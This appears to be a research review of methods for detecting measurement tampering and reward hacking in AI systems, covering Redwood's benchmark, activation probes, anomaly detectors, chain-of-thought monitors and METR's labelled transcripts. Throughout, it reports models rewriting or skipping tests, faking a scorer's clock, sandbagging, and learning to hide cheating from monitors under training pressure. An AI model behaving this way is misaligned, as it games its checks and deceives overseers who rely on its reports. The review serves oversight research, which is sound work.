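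The benchmark scores detectors by AUROC, computed only on real and fake positives. It excludes cases with any negative measurement because an agent has no reason to make a success look like a failure. Suppose a detector gives two real positives scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two fake positives scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in three of the four real-fake pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

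| Dataset | What a case contains | What the measurements check | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | The diamond is gone, but a rock and two altered functions produce the right readings |
| Generated stories | A story by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target | Whether an auditor would find the money in each of three checks | The AI plans to forge the bank's website and imitate its trading partners on the phone |
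| Text properties | A text and a list of rules for editing it | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Three other rules add these features, although the rule that matters does not apply |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, a proposed solution and 5 to 10 tests | Whether each test passes | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

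The stories come closest to the situation that worries ARC, because an AI in them often plans to deceive its overseers. Roger and colleagues made them harder to classify by including honest plans that sound suspicious, such as making money by hacking, and outsiders who try to make a success look like a failure. Nobody carries out the plans. GPT-4 predicts both what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be in the account, so "ground truth" here means GPT-4's prediction of how the story would end.

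The text dataset is very artificial, as Roger and colleagues admit. One text is a patent for part of an engine. The final rule applies only if the text contains an example, which this one doesn't. But its technical tone triggers a rule that adds happy anticipation, its scientific language triggers one that adds prediction markets, and its niche topic triggers one that adds an action film, so all three measurements are positive for the wrong reasons.

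The doubling function exploits a blind spot in the tests. This is not tampering in the sense used so far, because nobody changed the tests and they would have passed the function anyway. The function also falls outside Roger and colleagues' definition of tampering, because that definition covers only measurements robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance, and two tests with equal inputs are not that robust.

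### One vault program, line by line

The vault in these programs is a Python list that initially contains a diamond. The diamond has a shine and hardness of 5 and prints as "Diamond". A simplified fake positive looks like this:

| Line of code | Effect | Contents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `vault = Vault(items=[Diamond()])` | Creates the vault | Diamond |
| `vault.max_shine = lambda _: 5` | The protector replaces the shine check with a function that always returns 5 | Diamond |
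| `vault.insert(HardRock(), 0)` | The protector puts a rock as hard as the diamond at the front of the list | Rock, diamond |
| `vault.__repr__ = ...` | The protector makes the vault print as if it held a diamond, whatever is inside | Rock, diamond |
| `stolen = vault.pop()` | The robber takes the last item | Rock |
| `print(vault.max_shine())` | Prints 5, from the replaced function | Rock |
| `print(vault.max_hardness())` | Prints 5, the hardness of the rock | Rock |
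| `print(vault)` | Prints the false description | Rock |

All three readings are wrong. The protector disabled the shine check and the printed description, and the hardness check still works but is measuring a decoy.

A second program is the same except that the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list. The same command from the robber now removes the glass and leaves the diamond. All three readings are positive and correct. Both programs contain a decoy, so a detector cannot tell them apart by looking for one and has to work out which object the robber took.

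Roger and colleagues assembled the programs from 105 hand-written templates for actions. Trusted programs use only the 29 templates that never lead to tampering, while untrusted ones can also use the other 76. The dataset has eight versions, each omitting a random quarter of the 76. Each version has 5,000 trusted training programs, half of which keep the diamond, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative readings and 15% have mixed readings.

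### From predicting measurements to detecting tampering

Most of the methods begin with a measurement predictor, a language model that Roger and colleagues fine-tuned to read a case and predict each measurement, and whether all of them will be positive. It receives only the text, not the measurements, so a detector built on it could in principle judge a plan before anyone carries it out. The hope is that the predictor has to work out whether the diamond is still there to predict the measurements.

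For each case x, the predictor produces a list of activations h(x) at the end of the text. A probe turns them into a score,

score(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The probing methods differ mainly in which cases they train on and how they label them.

The simplest approach is to train a classifier on the trusted set alone, with the label 1 if all measurements are positive and 0 otherwise. Roger and colleagues tried this both by fine-tuning a whole model and by fitting only a probe to the measurement predictor. Either classifier may detect positive measurements rather than good outcomes, since the two always coincide in the trusted set. Another baseline uses the predictor's own estimate of the probability that all measurements will be positive. This separates real from fake positives only if that estimate is lower when there has been tampering.

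**Probing for evidence of tampering.** Mixed readings suggest that somebody tried to tamper and partly failed. The label is therefore

z = 1 if all measurements agree, and z = 0 if some are positive and others negative.

Training uses the trusted cases, where z is always 1, and the untrusted cases with mixed readings, where z is 0. The vault data has 5,000 programs in the first group and 3,000 in the second. Training excludes the other 17,000 because their readings agree, and tampering might have caused that agreement. The method works if a probe that has learned the signs of partial tampering also gives low scores to cases of complete tampering.

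A related method, the dirtiness probe, learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted positives include both real and fake cases, and the method relies on the fake ones differing more from the trusted positives than the real ones do.

**Probing after concept erasure.** Real and fake positives have the same readings, so information about the readings cannot separate them. Roger and colleagues removed it before training a probe on the trusted set. They took the average activations of untrusted cases whose measurements were all positive, and subtracted the average for the other untrusted cases. If d is the difference and n = d/|d| is the same direction with length 1, the erased activations are

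π(h) = h − (h · n) n.

As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose the activations contain just two numbers. The first is 1 if all readings are positive, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive (1, 0) and an ordinary failure (0, 0). If 20% of the positives are fake, as in the vault data, the positives average (1, 0.8) and the failures (0, 0), so d = (1, 0.8). Erasing this direction leaves one number per case, which is proportional to 0.2 for real positives, 0 for failures and −0.8 for fake positives. A probe trained on the trusted set learns that higher numbers mean success, so it ranks the fake positives lowest.

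If only 1% of the positives were fake, the number for real positives would shrink to 0.01, and the probe would have much less to learn from. This may help explain why concept erasure did best on the vault data when there were many fake positives relative to real ones.

**Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the whole predictor. A predictor might predict a positive reading either because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the sensor. The output for "all measurements are positive" should depend only on the first reason. Roger and colleagues therefore trained this output on everything except the untrusted positives, because it could learn from those that successful tampering also leads to positive readings. They continued to train the outputs for individual measurements on all cases.

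Their own check casts doubt on this explanation. Exclusion fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.89 on the vault data, but a version without the extra training on individual measurements had 0.90. Excluding the untrusted positives may help, but apparently not entirely for the reason they gave.

### Results on the four datasets

Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden ground-truth labels to estimate a ceiling for detector performance. The detectors did much better on the first two datasets than on the others.

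| Dataset | Language model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Codegen, 350 million parameters | All four new methods beat the baselines; the evidence probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91 |
| Generated stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | The evidence probe did best but stayed well below a nearly perfect ceiling; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | The evidence probe clearly beat the baselines but did not approach the ceiling |
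| Function correctness | Codegen, 2 billion | The baselines beat all the new methods |

On the stories, some probes trained on trusted data had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they usually ranked fake successes above real ones. They had evidently learned a feature associated with success in the simple, trusted stories but with fraud in the untrusted ones. More training on trusted data would not necessarily correct this.

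Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the vault. In one passage, they write that none of the methods comes close to the probe trained on ground truth, but their summary table lists four that do, and their discussion agrees with the table. They use "neither" for four methods in the first passage, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The contradiction matters less than it seems to, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1.0 and the evidence probe was therefore at most 0.07 below any possible ceiling.

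Several further tests support the vault result. The methods did about as well on programs with action templates that had not appeared in training, and when Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords with random letters. The random-letter test also makes the result less impressive in one respect, because it suggests that the model was finding patterns in the generated programs rather than drawing on a general understanding of code.

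A developer would also have to decide which cases to reject. Roger and colleagues treated the detector's scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fake positives and one for real ones, and set a cut-off meant to let 5% of the fakes through. The two best probes actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The researchers expect choosing a cut-off to be harder with real data, where different kinds of tampering could form several clusters.

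On the two weaker datasets, the language models had trouble predicting even the measurements, with AUROCs of only 0.75 to 0.84, against more than 0.9 for the vault and the stories. If a model predicts the test results poorly, its activations may contain little about whether the function is correct.

### Why tampering might leave a trace

Roger and colleagues think tampering may be easier to detect than other things a model knows, for two reasons.

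Failed tampering leaves inconsistent readings. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, that camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty vault. When an honest plan fails, both cameras usually show an empty vault. The evidence probe relies on this difference.

The other is ARC's idea that real and faked agreement have different causes. On trusted data, the shine, the hardness and the printed description agree because one diamond determines all three, whereas in the fake positive above, the protector arranged each one separately. If the predictor works out once whether the diamond is there and uses the answer for all three predictions, a tampered case should follow a different path through the network. Exclusion fine-tuning was a first attempt to exploit this difference. It assumes that the predictor does reuse a single answer in this way, which Roger and colleagues could not confirm.

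In their assessment, the vault and story datasets have both properties. The text dataset has only the second, because its measurements often disagree by chance. The function dataset lacks the first, because an innocent mistake can fail some tests and pass others, and it may lack the second as well. The detectors worked best where the expected structure was present. This fits the theory, but the datasets where they did worse were also harder for the language models to predict, and four datasets are too few to separate the two explanations.

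### Three sensors and a skilled tamperer

The evidence probe needs failed attempts to learn from, and a more skilled agent fails less often. Suppose the diamond has gone, and an agent tries to fake three sensors independently, with a chance p of success on each. The readings agree if it succeeds on all three or on none, so the chance of mixed readings is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

| Chance of faking each sensor | Attempts that fool all three | Attempts with mixed readings | Mixed cases per successful fake |
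|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 6 |
| 95% | 86% | 14% | 0.17 |
| 99% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

If an agent has a 50% chance of faking each sensor, there are six examples of failed tampering for every success, which gives a probe plenty to learn from. At 95%, there are six successes for every failure, so the probe has fewer failures to learn from when successful fakes are more common. The vault dataset has 1.5 mixed cases per fake positive, about what an agent with a 73% chance per sensor would produce, so Roger and colleagues tested the probe against a fairly clumsy tamperer.

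Reinforcement learning would push an agent toward tampering that is harder to detect. If the reward requires three positive readings, training reinforces tampering attempts that fool every sensor, but not those that leave evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the agent has to fake each sensor separately. If one change can falsify all the readings, as when the health agent edits its tracker's app, an attempt falsifies either all of them or none, so even an unskilled agent never produces mixed readings.

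Roger and colleagues anticipated the shortage of failed attempts and suggested two ways to create more. People could write examples of partial tampering, which should be easier than fooling every measurement. Developers could also train a copy of the agent with a smaller penalty for inconsistent readings and let it tamper in a safe environment. Either kind of example would help only if it resembled what the skilled agent does.

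The probe also failed, without any change in skill, on a version of the stories with an added passage that stated whether the auditor would notice anything. It apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence, not whether there was tampering. A capable AI that plans to deceive an auditor would probably consider the same question. Training the entire language model to recognise evidence of tampering, instead of only a probe, worked much better, and some variants had AUROCs of 0.9 to 0.95.

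### ACE, a detector that does not need failed attempts

A later method, presented in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), does not need mixed readings. In the trusted set, the rules "the outcome occurred" and "the measurements are positive" fit the labels equally well, so a model could learn either one. The method trains two classifiers on top of the same model and pushes them to learn different rules.

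Both classifiers have to give the correct answers on trusted cases. On untrusted cases, which have no labels, training makes them disagree, but only where they already disagree most. If p₁ is the first classifier's probability of a good outcome and p₂ is the second's probability of positive measurements, each untrusted case gets the value

(1 − p₁) × p₂.

A case with p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.9 gets 0.54, and one with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.95 gets about 0.10. Training selects the cases with the highest values and moves their p₁ towards 0 and their p₂ towards 1. It never pushes the classifiers towards a high p₁ and a low p₂, because in this benchmark a good outcome almost always comes with positive measurements. The developers have to guess the minimum share of cases on which the two rules differ. Daniels and colleagues set it at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives.

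They tested ACE on the vault and story datasets and reran the evidence probe for comparison. The probe's AUROCs were 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite for the original study. They suspect small differences in how they trained the measurement predictor explain the gap, and warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly. ACE came within 1% of the probe on the vault. On the stories, it clearly beat the baselines but not the probe.

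ACE achieved this without using any measurements from the untrusted set, so it may be an option against an agent whose tampering never visibly fails. However, nobody knew in advance that the two classifiers would differ in the intended way. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers could also satisfy the training objective by disagreeing over an irrelevant feature. The untrusted cases still have to include successful fakes, and a developer who doesn't know how common these are has little basis for choosing the minimum share.

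The rerun also suggests that the vault dataset is of little further use as a test, because a score of 0.985 leaves almost no room for a better method to improve on it.

### Measurements as weak supervision

Before the ACE paper appeared, its lead author, Oliver Daniels, reviewed the benchmark. He thought the boundary between measurement tampering and ordinary specification gaming was too unclear, since Roger and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can count as either, depending on how the reward is written. He also doubted that developers can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they will want AI to do. His third criticism was that hardly anyone had used the benchmark, and the paper had two citations at the time of the review. Daniels still considered the problem important and the datasets a useful test for detecting reward hacking in general.

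The function dataset supports the first criticism because it counts weak tests as tampering. The Redwood researchers have conceded that they don't have a precise enough definition to decide whether a dataset has the right structure.

The second criticism is the more serious one for grounded rewards. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant. It might resell bought electricity instead of generating any, or hack the meters. Enough independent measurements should reveal both, provided nobody interferes with them. Roger and colleagues accept that the approach covers only short-term, concrete results. Like Byrnes, they give alignment research as an example of work that may have no such results to measure, in which case even a perfect tampering detector would not help.

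The Redwood researchers defended their narrower problem by comparing it with weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI researchers had studied in 2023. In that work, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for future systems that learn from people who understand less than the systems do. The strong model should learn the truth rather than copy the weak supervisor's mistakes. Measurement tampering is a special case in which the weak supervisor is a set of measurements that are good enough unless someone interferes with them.

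OpenAI's approach relied partly on training the strong model to be confident, on the theory that the truth is more prominent in its activations than the supervisor's errors. The Redwood researchers doubt this for a model that has learned from human writing or from tampered measurements, since "what people will think" or "what the sensors will show" may be just as prominent. They argue similarly against asking a model whether the diamond is there. GPT-4 could answer such questions about the stories, but where a model understands more than people do, it may answer with what a person would believe. They consider tampering detection more promising because it can look for traces of failed attempts and for abnormal causes of agreement, neither of which exists when a person honestly misjudges an answer.

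One commenter replied that detecting bad behaviour afterwards was less than 5% of the problem, and that nearly all of it was making an AI that does not behave badly. Training with a detector also optimises the AI against that detector. The Redwood side described how they would still use one. An AI takes thousands of actions, human raters receive a report of all the consequences, and the AI trains on their ratings. The detector lowers the reward if the AI has tampered with any part of this process, including the report and the raters' feelings about it. They hope that all such tampering looks different inside the model from earning a good rating honestly.

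This plan relies on one detector to catch both measurement tampering and evaluator manipulation, but the benchmark includes little evaluator manipulation. Only the story dataset has a person to mislead, an auditor whom the AIs in some stories plan to deceive. The detector also wouldn't catch a model that benefits from something a rater overlooks without interfering with anything.

Another commenter thought the AI would find behaviour that had most of the benefits of tampering but that the detector did not count as tampering. The commenter also thought the AI would have an incentive not to develop a clear internal distinction between the two. In the REALab experiment, an agent learned to evade the detector it was trained against, which supports the worry about optimisation. However, that detector judged the agent's behaviour and not its activations, so the result does not show how quickly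 an agent would learn to evade a probe.

The benchmark cannot show this either, because Roger and colleagues did not train any model to tamper. They wrote the vault templates by hand and had GPT-4 write the stories, and the data did not change in response to a detector. They recommended training an agent that tampers as a next step, partly because a model that tampers itself must understand the tampering well enough for a detector to have something to find. Later reinforcement learning experiments did produce such agents, including Anthropic models that learned to make failed tests appear as passes, but those experiments were mainly about how cheating spreads.

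## Detectors tried on reward-trained language models

Redwood's benchmark uses invented cases of cheating, but other researchers have tested detectors on language models that cheat themselves. In some of these tests, the researchers trained or instructed a model to misbehave. In others, the misbehaviour arose while the model was being trained for reward. The difference matters because a detector can succeed on deliberately produced misbehaviour by recognising traces of the training or instructions used to produce it.

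### A sleeper-agent probe on an RLHF model

A "sleeper agent" is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to misbehave when a trigger appears in its prompt. One from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues writes flawed programs when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a probe that detects this misbehavior with almost no training data. Wen and colleagues tried the same approach on their own model, which wrote misleading programs even though nobody had deliberately trained it to.

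The probe needs access to the model's activations and two short exchanges. In both, a person asks an AI whether it is helpful. It answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations at one of the model's middle layers gives a direction,

d = h(no) − h(yes),

and the score of a new program is the projection of its activations onto d. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles that of an AI that denies being helpful. On the sleeper agent, the probe had an AUROC of 0.993 for detecting flawed programs.

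To improve the method's chances, Wen and colleagues replaced the single direction with a small neural network trained on the activations. They searched over layers and training settings and reported the best score they found. Picking the best of many settings usually inflates a detector's score, but on the RLHF model it was still not much better than guessing. They concluded that a detector's success on planted deception is a poor guide to whether it will catch unintended deception.

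The probe may also have failed because the RLHF model has no equivalent of a sleeper agent's trigger. A sleeper agent has to represent whether the trigger is present, because that determines which kind of program it writes, and a probe may need to detect only this. A model that gets a hard problem wrong may have nothing in its activations that marks the program as faulty. The test also measured whether the probe could separate correct programs from incorrect ones, which is different from separating honest mistakes from deception. So we can't tell from this result whether the RLHF model represented its errors and hid them or did not know about them.

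The replication dispute affects this interpretation more than the measurement. Chandna and colleagues retrained only a question-answering model, so their corrected experiment does not test the probe. But they also found that the original code had truncated about a third of the programming problems. If a program was wrong because of the missing text, the model could not have detected the error, and no probe could have read it from the activations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique used the model Fable 5 to search the original code and found possible bugs in the reinforcement learning algorithm, but had not checked them. If the bugs are real, they could have affected the programming model too.

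### EleutherAI's quirky models

Anomaly detectors, which ARC proposed for the vault problem, flag cases that differ from trusted ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors on the open models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The misbehaviour was planted by fine-tuning. The model learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and several other topics. The trusted set held easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set held hard questions with new names of both kinds, so a detector had to handle some inputs that were unfamiliar but normal.

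A typical detector measures how far a case's activations h lie from the trusted ones, using the Mahalanobis distance

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ describes how they vary. In effect, the formula measures distance in standard deviations. A shift of 3 is a distance of 3 in a direction where the trusted activations typically vary by 1, but 0.3 in a direction where they vary by 10.

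The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Arithmetic was easy on both models, and the best detectors often reached 1.0. On Llama's other tasks, the averages were all close to chance or below it. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, science questions or logical inference, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the rule for city populations and sentiment, and the best detectors reached only 0.58 on city populations and 0.74 on sentiment.

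Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. A method that also used the unlabelled test cases scored 0.94 and 0.79. No detector was effective on every model and task. Both methods scored lower on Llama, the more capable model, so anomalies may become harder to find as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Using several detectors at once would not obviously help. Most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed in the same places, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network contributed to an answer were more independent, but simply combining them with the others did not improve results.

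Johnston and colleagues also adapted the sleeper-agent probe, using common misconceptions and correct statements as examples. The adapted probe averaged 0.64 on Mistral. As in Wen and colleagues' test, a method that had been nearly perfect on a sleeper agent did much worse when the errors didn't come from planted deception.

Planting a behavior in a model can make it too easy to detect. An earlier version of the quirky datasets used just two names, Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by noticing that the name was not Alice. It would not have that cue with an agent that tampers with a sensor. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks.

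### Probes trained on examples of cheating

Developers who already have examples of reward hacking can train a probe on them directly. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the examples in *School of Reward Hacks* and another on ordinary instructions. They used a separate network to break the copies' activations into simpler features, then trained the probe to distinguish the two copies by those features.

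The researchers tested the monitor on copies whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking, none of which it had encountered. They compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most hacks and raises few false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 on the mixed and fully hack-trained copies. It was lowest for Llama with 5% hacking data.

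The misbehaviour was planted, and the labels recorded which copy of the model had written an answer, not whether the answer involved cheating. A monitor can partly match these labels by detecting the effects of fine-tuning. Its signal was also strongest early in Llama's reasoning but late in Qwen's, so a developer could not choose one point to check in every model.

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled individual attempts instead. Their agent, the open model Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. In one version of the task, it could rewrite the tests, which is measurement tampering. In the other, it could change only its own program, but it could still cheat by recognising the visible test inputs and printing the expected outputs, which exploits a blind spot. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged which attempts contained a shortcut. The researchers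 trained on 133,009 attempts and tested on 40,552 from different problems.

Their main measure is an AUROC that compares only attempts at the same problem, so a detector can't raise its score by learning which problems are easy to cheat on.

| Detector | Agent can edit the tests | Agent cannot edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked to judge the attempt | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 |
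| Probe on activations | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Several probes and file features combined | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Overall, the combined detector scored 0.997. But when the agent could edit the tests, the file features alone scored higher than the probe, and just checking whether the test file had changed scored 0.92. This tampering left an obvious mark outside the model, so the high scores are little evidence that the detectors would catch tampering that leaves no such mark.

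The choice of labels mattered more than the choice of detector. An agent's shortcut can fail, for example when it weakens one test but still fails another. When Jiang and colleagues counted only successful exploits as cheating, every failed attempt was labelled innocent. Detectors trained on these labels still recognised successful exploits, but on the tasks with editable tests, their AUROCs for recognising attempts of any kind were only 0.13 to 0.65, compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for detectors trained to recognise attempts. Redwood's best probe on the vault data also depended on failed tampering.

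The prompt elicited most of this cheating. It told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the version with protected tests it also said that hard-coding outputs was acceptable. Access to the tests mattered more than this encouragement. When Jiang and colleagues removed the encouragement, the cheating rate with protected tests fell from about 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests it stayed about the same, at 16.3% before and 19.5% after, although the prompt still told the agent that it could edit both files.

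The detectors mostly worked on these new attempts without retraining. Their thresholds were set to give a 1% false alarm rate on the original test set. When the tests were editable, the detectors caught 76–96% of shortcuts and flagged 1.5–3.0% of honest attempts. When the tests were protected, they caught 70–87% of shortcuts, but there were only 37.

### Putting the probe into the reward

The tampering detector in REALab failed once an agent trained against it. To find out whether their probe would fail too, Jiang and colleagues subtracted its score from the agent's reward:

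reward = R − λψ.

The agent's reward is R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the probe's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the probe gives a shortcut 0.9 and an honest attempt 0.1. With λ = 10, a successful shortcut gets 1 − 9 = −8 and an honest failure gets −1, so the agent gets a higher reward by failing honestly. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut gets 0.55 and the honest failure gets −0.05, so the agent still gets a higher reward by cheating, despite the shortcut's high probe score.

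The results matched this arithmetic. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the agent's passing solutions cheated after training. With λ at 2 or 10, the share that cheated was 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. With λ at 0.5, the share that cheated was 81%, about the same as with no penalty. With λ at 1, it was 30% after 120 training steps but fell to zero with longer training.

An attempt can pass the tests honestly and still be wrong. Under the strong penalties, only 16–17% of attempts were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests. That was still clearly more than the 3–6% without a penalty, so the probe did more than discourage cheating.

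A detector based on the words in the code failed under the same pressure. Its AUROC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. The agent had learned to write its shortcuts mostly without comments, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The activation probe, which was not part of that agent's reward, still flagged 96% of these shortcuts.

A penalty based on the simple file features also resisted evasion for 240 steps, so the probe's resistance does not establish that activations are harder to disguise than text. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning gave models an incentive to evade monitors of their activations. Their own training runs lasted at most 360 steps on one small model, and they tried no attack designed to defeat the probe. A larger model trained for longer might learn to evade it.

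### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

Chain-of-thought monitors don't need access to activations, but they work only if the model's reasoning reflects what it is doing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) reports the main early test, on a reasoning model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model found two hacks that worked across many tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests.

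Nobody had planted these two hacks. The monitor, GPT-4o, was a weaker model than the agent. It caught 95% of instances of the hacks when it could read both the agent's reasoning and its actions, but 60% when it could read only the actions. The agent often stated its plan outright in its reasoning, which made the cheating much easier to recognise than from the code alone.

The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under strong optimisation, the agent continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intent in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it. The agent was penalised only for cheating that the monitor could detect, so leaving the plan out of its reasoning avoided the penalty as effectively as not cheating.

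Google reported similar evidence in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

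| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% refers to terminology, not to the number of hacks the model discussed openly. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks and the number grew by 26%, as the solution features did. The reasoning would then have mentioned about 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10%, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. The true numbers may differ, since the solution features are only signs of hacking, but the example shows why the fall in terminology does not imply a fall in cheating.

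Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever determined the reward, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions, although the comparison covers only two runs. At the end of the first run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so a monitor would have become less useful but still had some value.

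In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This keeps the monitors useful, but it means that developers can use an alarm to find and repair a weak training environment, not to lower the reward for the behaviour that set it off. Mowshowitz also notes that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. Keeping monitors out of the reward therefore removes one cause of unreadable reasoning, but not a model's ability to conceal its plans.

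### METR's labelled transcripts

Researchers need cases with known answers to measure how often a monitor is right. METR built the MALT dataset (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts, 2025) for this purpose from its own evaluations of AI agents. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

The reward hacks arose without prompting, but METR found only 103. In one, an agent asked to speed up a training script presented the original reference model as one it had newly trained. METR also tried instructing models to hack, but this did not work well. Another 1,505 transcripts show sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and related behaviour that METR had instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce. A second model then edited the reasoning to remove references to the instructions. Most of the remaining transcripts are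 benign. People had checked 1,014 of these, and METR expects about 6% of the 8,229 unchecked ones to be mislabelled.

The monitors were ordinary language models with a prompt. They read a transcript in pieces and scored each piece from 0 to 10. On the checked transcripts, the best had AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. When METR allowed a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacks and 78% of sandbagging.

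Whether that is good enough depends on how common cheating is. At the 0.7% rate that METR found for o3 on HCAST, 1,000 runs would contain seven hacks, and the best monitor would catch about six. It would also flag about 50 honest runs, so a person would have to read roughly nine transcripts for each hack found. This is manageable in an evaluation but expensive in a service with millions of users.

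Some of the misses were basic. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a calculation instead replaced the clock its scorer used, so time appeared to pass 1,000 times more slowly. A comment in the code described the change as shrinking the scorer's notion of time. The monitor, o4-mini, scored the transcript 0, and its output included the claim that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR expects better prompts and stronger models to help.

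Hiding the reasoning from the monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, in contrast to OpenAI's result. METR suggests that an attempted hack normally appears in the agent's code, whereas a plan to underperform may appear only in its reasoning. But few of the reward hacks came with visible reasoning, so the comparison is weak. The two results may also differ because they involved different hacks.

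METR also rewrote the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer, full of digressions or a mixture of languages, and the monitors did about as well as before. But these edits mostly disguised what the model had written, whereas training in the OpenAI and Google experiments led models to leave information out, which is harder for a monitor that depends on that information.

METR's method of finding examples may make the monitors look better than they are. METR searched for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from automated classifiers, and then had people review the results. This search would probably have missed a hack with a plausible score and no suspicious language, and such a hack could be among the unchecked transcripts labelled as benign.

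### Misled raters and altered measurements

None of these studies tested one detector on both people whom a reward-trained model had misled and measurements that an agent had altered.

| Detector | What it needs | Tested on misled people? | Tested on altered measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe tried by Wen and colleagues | Activations and a few labelled examples | Yes, on a model whose wrong programs had misled raters | No |
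| Johnston and colleagues' anomaly detectors | Activations and trusted cases | No | No |
| Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor | Activations from an ordinary and a hack-trained copy | No | Not separately |
| Jiang and colleagues' probe | Activations and labelled attempts | No | Yes, rewritten tests |
| OpenAI's reasoning monitor | Readable reasoning | No | Yes, skipped tests |
| METR's transcript monitors | Transcripts | Only instructed sandbagging | Yes, including a replaced clock |

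METR came closest, using the same language models with different prompts to look for tampering and for sandbagging, in which an agent pretends to struggle with a task. Sandbagging is a form of evaluator manipulation because the agent is trying to give its evaluators a false belief about its abilities. But the sandbagging was planted and earned the agent no reward, and METR did not measure whether it would have fooled a person.

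Williams and colleagues filtered user feedback with a judge model, which fills part of the gap because it checked for manipulation that had arisen in training. It missed much of that manipulation. Its task was harder than checking for a changed test file, because advice against booking a table can be honest or manipulative, and the wording alone may not show which.
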